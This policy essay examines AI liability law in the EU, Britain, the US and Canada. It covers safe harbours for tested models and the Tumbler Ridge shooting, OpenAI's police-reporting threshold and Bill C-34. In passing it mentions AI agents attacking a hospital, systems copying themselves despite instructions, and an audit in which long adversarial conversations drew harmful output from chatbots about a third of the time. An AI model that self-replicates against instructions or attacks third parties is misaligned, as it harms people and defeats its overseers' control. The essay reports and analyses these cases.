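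Testers can also cause harm. The UK institute ran the July tests in which agents acted against real people, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Anyone who suffered a loss might have sued the institute as well as the developer. American law protects officials' policy choices from such claims, but not all their mistakes. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine sue the government, because they alleged that officials had approved the vaccine without following mandatory testing rules.

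### The law in December 2026

#### Europe

A new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which the 1985 directive had left in doubt. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the safety rules that apply to it and any relevant intervention by an authority. If the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model because it was dangerous, a victim could rely on that order. Judges must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.

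Passing a test does not give a developer equivalent protection. The developer has a defence if a legal requirement caused the defect and, in most countries, if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Test results would be important evidence of whether the defect was discoverable. If an institute had already found it, the developer could hardly argue that it was undiscoverable.

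The directive would help the patient but not the hospital, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use for work. The hospital would have to rely on national law, which varies across the EU's 27 members.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

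Britain has kept its version of the 1985 rules, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It covers goods but probably not software that a customer uses over the internet, so a British patient would most likely have to prove negligence.

#### The United States

Most American liability law is state law, and Congress has passed no general act on liability for AI. On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service.

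*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as the strongest of three main proposals on frontier AI. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would seem to cover the hospital, the patient and Hugging Face, but apparently not an attack that a model carries out on a criminal's instructions. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the draft became law.

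Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections, in her office's 19 November press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main proposals would displace stronger state laws, a marked change from earlier in the year. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

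Displacing state law in this way is called preemption, and it can remove victims' claims as well as state regulations. After *Riegel*, a clause that forbids states from imposing "requirements" on AI developers might stop a patient from suing in a state court, even if its drafters were thinking only of audits and paperwork. Some proposals clearly cover liability. The Senate removed a clause from the 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including liability rules, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site.

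Two bills from 2025 show how differently Congress could handle the matter.

- The RISE Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes an error while using its product. The developer would first have to publish a model card, which describes the model, and its key design specifications. State claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would survive.
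- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress, would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers and against businesses that deploy AI. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that it would override state law only where the two conflict.

Congress had not passed either by early December, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse.

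In September a group of senators discussed a general duty of care for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the proposal would also override state AI laws. The duty resembles the one in negligence law, but a company would answer to an official for breaching it. Unless the act also let victims sue, a developer could breach the duty without owing them compensation.

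The administration has rejected a general liability shield. On 21 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government would not take over responsibility from the companies. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent complained that the laboratories were warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking for protection from liability. Bessent called that "good business for them, bad business for the American people", and said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

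An interview does not bind Congress or the courts, but it makes a liability shield less likely while this administration is in office. It also matters because officials had spent the summer reviewing models and helping to choose who could use them, and a company might want to tell a jury that the government had approved its release. Bessent held that such involvement did not make the government responsible for what followed.

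### Whether a tested model should have a safe harbour

The best reason to offer a safe harbour is that institutes need access to models. Companies have less reason to volunteer for testing if it creates evidence for future lawsuits and brings no legal benefit. Protection from some claims might persuade a reluctant developer to grant access.

Developers could also plan better. A jury sees one terrible injury and may give too little weight to the people the model helped, whereas expert testers can consider the model as a whole. A small company might not survive even a lawsuit it eventually won.

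Congress has made a similar bargain before. After the attacks of September 2001, companies worried about ruinous claims if a product such as a bomb detector failed to stop a terrorist. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, they can ask the Department of Homeland Security to assess a product. If the department approves it, the Act limits the company's liability for a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department makes it carry. Victims therefore keep a source of compensation, which the Illinois bill would not guarantee.

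But a frontier model is much harder to assess than a single-purpose bomb detector, because it has thousands of uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. Test scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do, which is too weak a basis for promising immunity. A developer with immunity would also have less reason to buy a safeguard that the testers had not thought of, even if it cost £5 million and would prevent £10 million in expected harm.

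The testers would also come under more pressure. If a favourable result could save a company billions, its lawyers would dispute the wording of the findings, and the US centre, with about 30 staff, would be badly placed to resist. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, commented on a framework under which the centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute's commentary presented liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the framework's other duties. If a missed deadline also gave developers immunity, they would benefit from keeping the centre short of staff.

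Much of this criticism applies to full immunity. A legislature could instead protect tested developers only from punitive damages, provided that they gave the testers full information and fixed any serious problems the testers found. The patient would still receive compensation for her injury, and the company would have less to fear from a record of its own tests. Protection could also be limited to the version and the dangers that the institute examined, so that a good result on biological weapons would not help a company whose agent had attacked a hospital. Alternatively, courts could treat testing as one factor among several. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability includes pre-deployment testing among the factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective.

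Of these, limiting punitive damages seems the most promising, because it addresses the reason to avoid testing while harming victims relatively little. It would still weaken the deterrent against the worst conduct, so legislators would have to deny that protection to companies that ignored a warning.

### Losses larger than a firm can pay

All of these rules work badly if the damage exceeds the company's assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The chance of that damage is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose between three safety regimes. The table adds the amount the developer should expect to pay under strict liability, given that it cannot pay more than its $5 billion.

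| Regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Developer's expected bill | Cost plus bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society as a whole. It costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion in expected damage. But the developer does best with the basic regime, because once it went bankrupt, other people would bear most of the loss.

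These figures only partly support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would give the developer a stronger incentive to be careful because a company that takes reasonable care can escape liability. If a court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than paying $60 million. But a court that applied the Hand formula would require the comprehensive regime, and no company would spend $200 million to save $60 million unless it had other reasons. A negligence rule would also leave victims with nothing if the court found that the developer had been careful.

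A company that expects to be ruined by a lawsuit has little left to lose from another disaster, so it might rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having employed independent evaluators. This would give directors a reason to employ them, but the directors' personal wealth would cover little of a $200 billion liability.

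Compulsory insurance would go further. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every operator of a large American nuclear reactor must carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any loss beyond that. AI developers could pool their risks in the same way, and insurers could use an institute's test results to charge careless companies more. But insurers have decades of records on reactors and hardly any on frontier models. And $16 billion would cover less than a tenth of the loss in Ramakrishnan's example.

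Money also cannot compensate people for a disaster that kills most of them. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of losses on this scale beforehand, and give independent people the power to check that they have.

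## The argument that safety grants do not settle the law

A government can pay scientists to study the dangers of AI without deciding who must prevent them or who must pay for the damage. Canada did this in June 2025, when its institute announced ten research grants but ministers did not announce a bill. One claim about such grants is that they leave these legal questions unresolved. A stronger claim is that they delay the answers or substitute for them.

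### The argument and the stronger claim

People usually make the argument in pieces. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for the institute, but Godbillon-Vasseur and Kramer, in *Canada’s National AI Strategy*, pointed out that it set no timetable for legislation and did not mention liability laws. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, an opinion piece for a public-interest law clinic, wrote that "voluntary undertakings are not a substitute for clear regulatory standards". She was writing about an AI company's promises, not about grants. The whole argument, which none of these writers sets out, would run like this:

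1. Research grants produce knowledge about AI systems and their risks.
2. Decisions on liability, oversight and legislation assign duties, costs and powers to particular people.
3. Knowledge alone does not make that assignment.
4. So a government that has funded research still has those decisions to make.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Facts about a risk do not determine how much of it people should accept or who should bear it, a point that philosophers trace to David Hume's warning against inferring what ought to be from what is. Even if everyone agrees on what ought to happen, nobody has a legal duty to do it until someone with authority creates that duty.

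Seat belts are a good example. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and researchers soon had strong evidence that belts saved lives. Ontario became the first Canadian province to make people wear them in 1976, and New York the first American state in 1984. Legislators in New Hampshire could read the same studies, but they have let adults go without belts for decades. They may value personal freedom more, or supporters of a belt law may have lacked the votes. Better crash data would not remove either obstacle.

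Put this way, the argument is close to a truism, and it is not an objection to research, since evidence about seat belts surely helped persuade the legislators who did act.

The stronger claim is that grants delay legislation. They could do so because a minister under pressure can point to them as proof of action, and legislators may prefer to wait for the results. But a government that funds research and introduces no bill may just have little interest in regulating, in which case cancelling the grants would not have produced a law. The claim needs evidence such as a cabinet paper that recommended dropping a bill because research was under way, or a comparison of similar countries in which those that funded more research legislated later.

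### An institute that knew every risk

A hypothetical institute has scientists who know the true probability of every harm under every possible rule. Parliament asks them when a chatbot company should tell the police about a user who writes about violence.

Suppose the company flags 10,000 accounts in a year. The scientists know that 100 of these users each have a 1-in-10 chance of attacking someone, and that the other 9,900 each have a 1-in-1,000 chance.

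| Rule | People reported | Likely attackers among them | Harmless people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only the high-risk group | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Report everyone flagged | 10,000 | about 20 | about 9,980 |

The broader rule would alert the police to about ten more attackers. It would also expose about 9,890 more harmless people to investigation, including novelists, frightened teenagers and people who were only venting. A bereaved parent and a privacy campaigner could accept every number in the table and still choose different rules.

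Parliament would have other questions that the scientists could not answer for it:

- Does the duty to report fall on the company that trained the model, or on the one that built the chatbot?
- If the company reports nobody and a user kills someone, do the victims, the company or the taxpayers bear the cost?
- If the police search the home of a harmless user, can that person claim compensation, and from whom?
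- Who may inspect the company's records, and what penalty does it face for hiding them?
- Who hears an appeal, and who may change the rule next year?

Perfect knowledge would nevertheless settle a great deal. Victims could more easily prove that a company's decision had raised their risk, and lobbyists could no longer exaggerate the cost of a safeguard. If one rule were known to catch more attackers and trouble fewer harmless people than the alternatives, hardly anyone would defend the alternatives. Real institutes have far from perfect knowledge, so research could still change many minds.

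A legislature could also write a rule that leaves scientists to settle each case, for example that companies must report anyone whose chance of attacking someone exceeds 1 in 100. But legislators would first have to choose that threshold and give the rule legal force. The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act works similarly, since engineers count the computation but politicians decided the legal consequences of exceeding the threshold.

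### Canada's lapsed bill and its first grants

Canada's government, under Justin Trudeau, introduced Bill C-27 in 2022, which contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have placed duties on the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems, though it left ministers to decide later which systems those were. Parliament was still considering the bill when the government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024, so ministers were then pursuing research and legislation together.

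Bill C-27 lapsed when Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended the session and all government bills still before the House. An election followed. The grants cannot have caused this, because the institute had not yet awarded any. Catherine Régis, who co-directs the institute's research programme, explained the purpose of the first grants to The Logic, a Canadian business news site: "we really need to have solid research to guide policy". The grants can serve that purpose only if someone intends to make policy.

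When the institute announced the ten projects that June, Mark Carney's government had not indicated whether it would revive the bill or write a similar one, iNFOnews noted. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known grant recipient, led one of the projects. He evidently did not think a law should wait for his results, since in 2024 he had urged a parliamentary committee to put one in place immediately, even if it was imperfect. He wanted it to cover systems that could help people design weapons or cyberattacks, or that found ways to copy themselves despite instructions not to.

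A shift from safety towards adoption probably explains Canada's lack of an AI bill better than C$1 million of grants does. Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, did not cite the grants as a reason for having no bill. He said he would not revive the old act but would consider which parts to carry forward, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. He wanted rules that were "light, tight, [and] right", and was pressing Canadian companies hard to adopt AI. Governments elsewhere were making the same shift, which Régis said worried her.

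### Tumbler Ridge and the examination of OpenAI

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June, after its automated system flagged conversations describing gun violence. Some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police. But Giansante reports that the company's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning", and OpenAI concluded that the messages fell short. After the ban, the attacker opened a second account.

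OpenAI had made the kind of choice that even a perfect institute could not make for Parliament, and no Canadian law clearly specified what the company should choose. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said the case showed why companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds".

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February and threatened to change the law quickly if the company did not improve. Solomon complained afterwards that it had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its rules and would report the same account to the police if it discovered the account now. It also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems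 use to detect possible violence.

The threat of a law had led OpenAI to change its rules within two days, faster than any actual law could have. But OpenAI could reverse the changes just as quickly, and outsiders could not check whether it was following the new rules. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, told Osman that threatening regulation in this way was the wrong approach and that "regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it".

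#### What the Canadian institute was asked to do

Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian institute to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. OpenAI had also agreed to write a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users, and BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that Solomon wanted the institute to examine that too.

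On 10 April the minister announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. "We will get accountability," he said, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Less than three weeks later, and eight weeks after the meeting with Altman, he said the process was not finished. Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026) reported that the institute was still working out exactly what OpenAI would hand over, including sensitive information about its algorithms.

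The institute does not appear to have published any findings about OpenAI since. Its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists no such report, though the institute added a blog post in July on what information evaluators should share with the public. The staff may have advised Solomon privately, as he had asked. If so, members of Parliament have been debating a law on chatbots without seeing the government's study of the case that prompted much of the debate.

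Solomon also promised more than the institute could deliver when he spoke of "accountability". A good report could explain how OpenAI set its threshold and why its staff disagreed, but holding the company to account requires the power to impose a consequence, which the institute lacks. Solomon had also warned OpenAI that "the hammer comes down" if it failed to protect children, which suggests he knew that a report would not be enough.

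### The planned regulator

The government published its AI strategy on 4 June 2026. Six days later Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. A new privacy bill was also introduced before Parliament's summer break. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that all three came within two weeks.

Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee social media services and AI chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, a chatbot company would have to design its service to be safer for children, reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content or behaves harmfully, and have emergency measures for crises. It would also have to publish a "digital safety plan" explaining how it met these duties. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, including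 material that incites violence, encourages a child to self-harm or promotes terrorism.

Unlike the institute, the commission could enforce its decisions. According to *Canada's social media ban also takes aim at AI chatbots* (Stan, 2026), it could audit and inspect companies, order them to comply, and fine them up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The official summary does not mention a power to approve chatbots before release.

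In September, Solomon described the commission as "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines" (McLauchlan, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). A fine of 3% of revenue could reach C$1 billion only for a company that takes in more than C$33 billion a year. Solomon's figure is therefore realistic for the largest technology companies, but not for most of those the bill would cover.

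#### What the bill would still leave open

The bill would answer several questions that the perfect institute had to leave to Parliament. It sets out who may inspect a company's records and what the company risks by disobeying, but it is less clear about the threshold for calling the police. Companies would have to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* similarly describes a duty to be open about "reporting thresholds in crisis situations".

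Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose its test of "credible and imminent planning" in advance, and officials or journalists might have objected to it. But the rule would not have set a threshold itself, and the company could apparently have kept its test unless the commission found that its safety plan fell short. The bill therefore only partly addresses Eby's complaint that companies choose for themselves when to call the police.

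The government's summary does not mention liability, so victims would still depend on the general law for compensation. The bill also does not deal directly with most of the dangers Bengio described in 2024. A model that copied itself to other computers, for example, would not obviously fall under any of the seven kinds of harmful content.

Parliament has not passed the bill. On 23 October it was still waiting for its second-reading debate, the first full debate on a bill's principles (Griffin, 2026, *‘Waiting too long’*). By 5 December it had reached the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one more day of testimony to hear and would consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form, but the commission does not exist yet.

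Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary has asked the committee to make the bill more specific by requiring safety plans to cover addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and safeguards for interaction. Researchers can advise on all of these topics, and probably know more about them than most politicians do. But if members of Parliament leave the topics out of the bill, a company can argue that its plan doesn't have to cover all of them.

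### Whether research delayed Canada's law

The best evidence for the stronger claim is Solomon's answer on 30 April to a question about regulation after Tumbler Ridge. He said the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate", meaning the information that the institute was seeking from OpenAI. The minister was giving the institute's unfinished work as his reason for waiting.

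It is weak evidence, though. The work was an examination of one company, not a research grant, and the wait was short. Miller introduced Bill C-34 six weeks later, before any findings were published. Even if the examination had held up the bill from the day Solomon first announced it, the delay would have been 14 weeks. Ministers were already drafting an online harms bill in February, but they did not decide to include chatbots until some time between then and June. The shooting and the arguments that followed therefore seem to have widened the bill, whether or not the examination delayed it.

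The idea that research replaced legislation fits the facts even less well. According to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*, the strategy that increased the institute's funding also promised new laws on privacy and online safety, and the government introduced both within weeks.

It is harder to tell whether research is serving as a substitute for a law on the dangers of frontier models. Canada has funded research on these dangers since 2025 and has no bill aimed at them. That would be consistent with substitution, but also with a government that does not want to burden an industry it hopes will grow.

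Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of safety research funding on regulation, because there are few cases and they differ in many other ways. Britain spends far more on its institute than Canada does and has no statute on frontier AI, while the EU both tests models and regulates them. But the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any country had an AI safety institute, so the EU could hardly have used one as an excuse to delay regulation.

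### Whether evidence must come first

Solomon defended waiting with the legal saying that hard cases make bad laws, which is a serious argument. If Parliament, in its grief, had ordered companies in February to report every user who described violence, it would have chosen something like the second row of the table, and might have made people less safe as well as less free. Police with 10,000 names to check could easily reach the 100 dangerous people too late. A government that understood how OpenAI's systems sorted users would be less likely to make that mistake.

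But some laws produce the evidence a government lacks. Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions they suspect involve money laundering or terrorist financing. Canada's financial intelligence agency passes information from these reports to the police. It also studies the reports for new laundering methods and tells banks what to look for. If the government had waited to require reports until it fully understood money laundering, officials would have had far less to study.

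Parliament could start by requiring chatbot companies to tell a public body how many accounts they flagged, how many they reported to the police and what the police found, without naming anyone. After a year or two, researchers could fill in the table with real numbers, and Parliament could set a threshold with much less guesswork. The drafters would have to define a "flagged" account and would probably get the definition slightly wrong at first, but an error in these statistics would not lead the police to visit anyone.

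Solomon said that the government did not understand "the black box" of OpenAI's enforcement threshold. That is a good reason to hesitate before setting a threshold by law, but also a reason to make companies disclose how their thresholds work. The institute spent weeks negotiating for information that a short statute could have required OpenAI to provide.

### Whether the courts already have an answer

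A country with no AI statute still has liability law, and judges must decide the cases people bring. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims began suing OpenAI in California in April, without waiting for Parliament to act. British Columbia and the local school board followed with their own suit on 21 September, which was the 38th case over the shooting in that court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026).

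The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, victim services, and the demolition and replacement of the school. It makes eight claims, including that the company negligently failed to warn the police and that it supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse. No court has ruled on any of them. OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of any of the cases, but says they should be heard in British Columbia.

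The main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient at a University of California clinic told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Judges thus created a duty to warn without waiting for legislators, and they could extend it to AI companies.

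Judges could also refuse, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, whereas a chatbot company may know only an email address and some alarming messages. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. If judges applied a similar limit to chatbots, the families might have to prove that the messages pointed to particular victims.

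Sharma points out that when British Columbia sued to recover public money from the tobacco industry, and later from the opioid industry, it relied on acts written for the purpose in 2000 and 2018. Each act gave the government a direct right to sue. The province has no such act for AI, so it has to persuade an American court that the general law of negligence covers the cost of a new school.

Lawsuits can also force the disclosure of information. On 4 December The Logic reported that an American judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. The families' lawyers could ask a judge for such an order, but the institute had to negotiate.

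Canada therefore already has rules on who pays. When a legislature does nothing, those rules assign the loss, even if nobody yet knows exactly how. The argument about grants survives this objection if its conclusion is only that research money does not change the existing assignment of duties and costs, whatever a court eventually finds that assignment to be.

### Whether research leads to law

Research might also speed up legislation, and Britain offers some evidence of this. Prime Minister Burnham read out the UK institute's warning just before he proposed his four principles, and the parliamentary committee that called for new laws praised the institute's work. The institute may well have influenced both, but several serious incidents that summer had also alarmed politicians. Britain has still not passed a law on frontier AI, so the institute has at most helped create demand for one.

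In Canada, by contrast, ministers acted after a mass shooting and a Wall Street Journal report about what OpenAI had known. No grant or government test had uncovered the problem, and probably none could have, because the crucial facts were in a company's private records.

Research has played a larger part since the bill appeared. Owen's centre at McGill, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, tested four leading chatbots against the harms the bill lists, using long conversations like those a determined user might have. Its *Online Harms AI Audit* found that roughly one in three attacks ended with the chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. Protection varied widely between the products, so at least some companies could probably do better with existing methods.

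The committee can use these results when it considers amendments in the new year. The researchers took their list of harms from the bill, so the bill influenced the research before becoming law. If it passes, the commission will have to decide whether a chatbot that failed one in three such attacks in the audit has broken its duty to act responsibly. Parliament has not yet said what failure rate would be too high.
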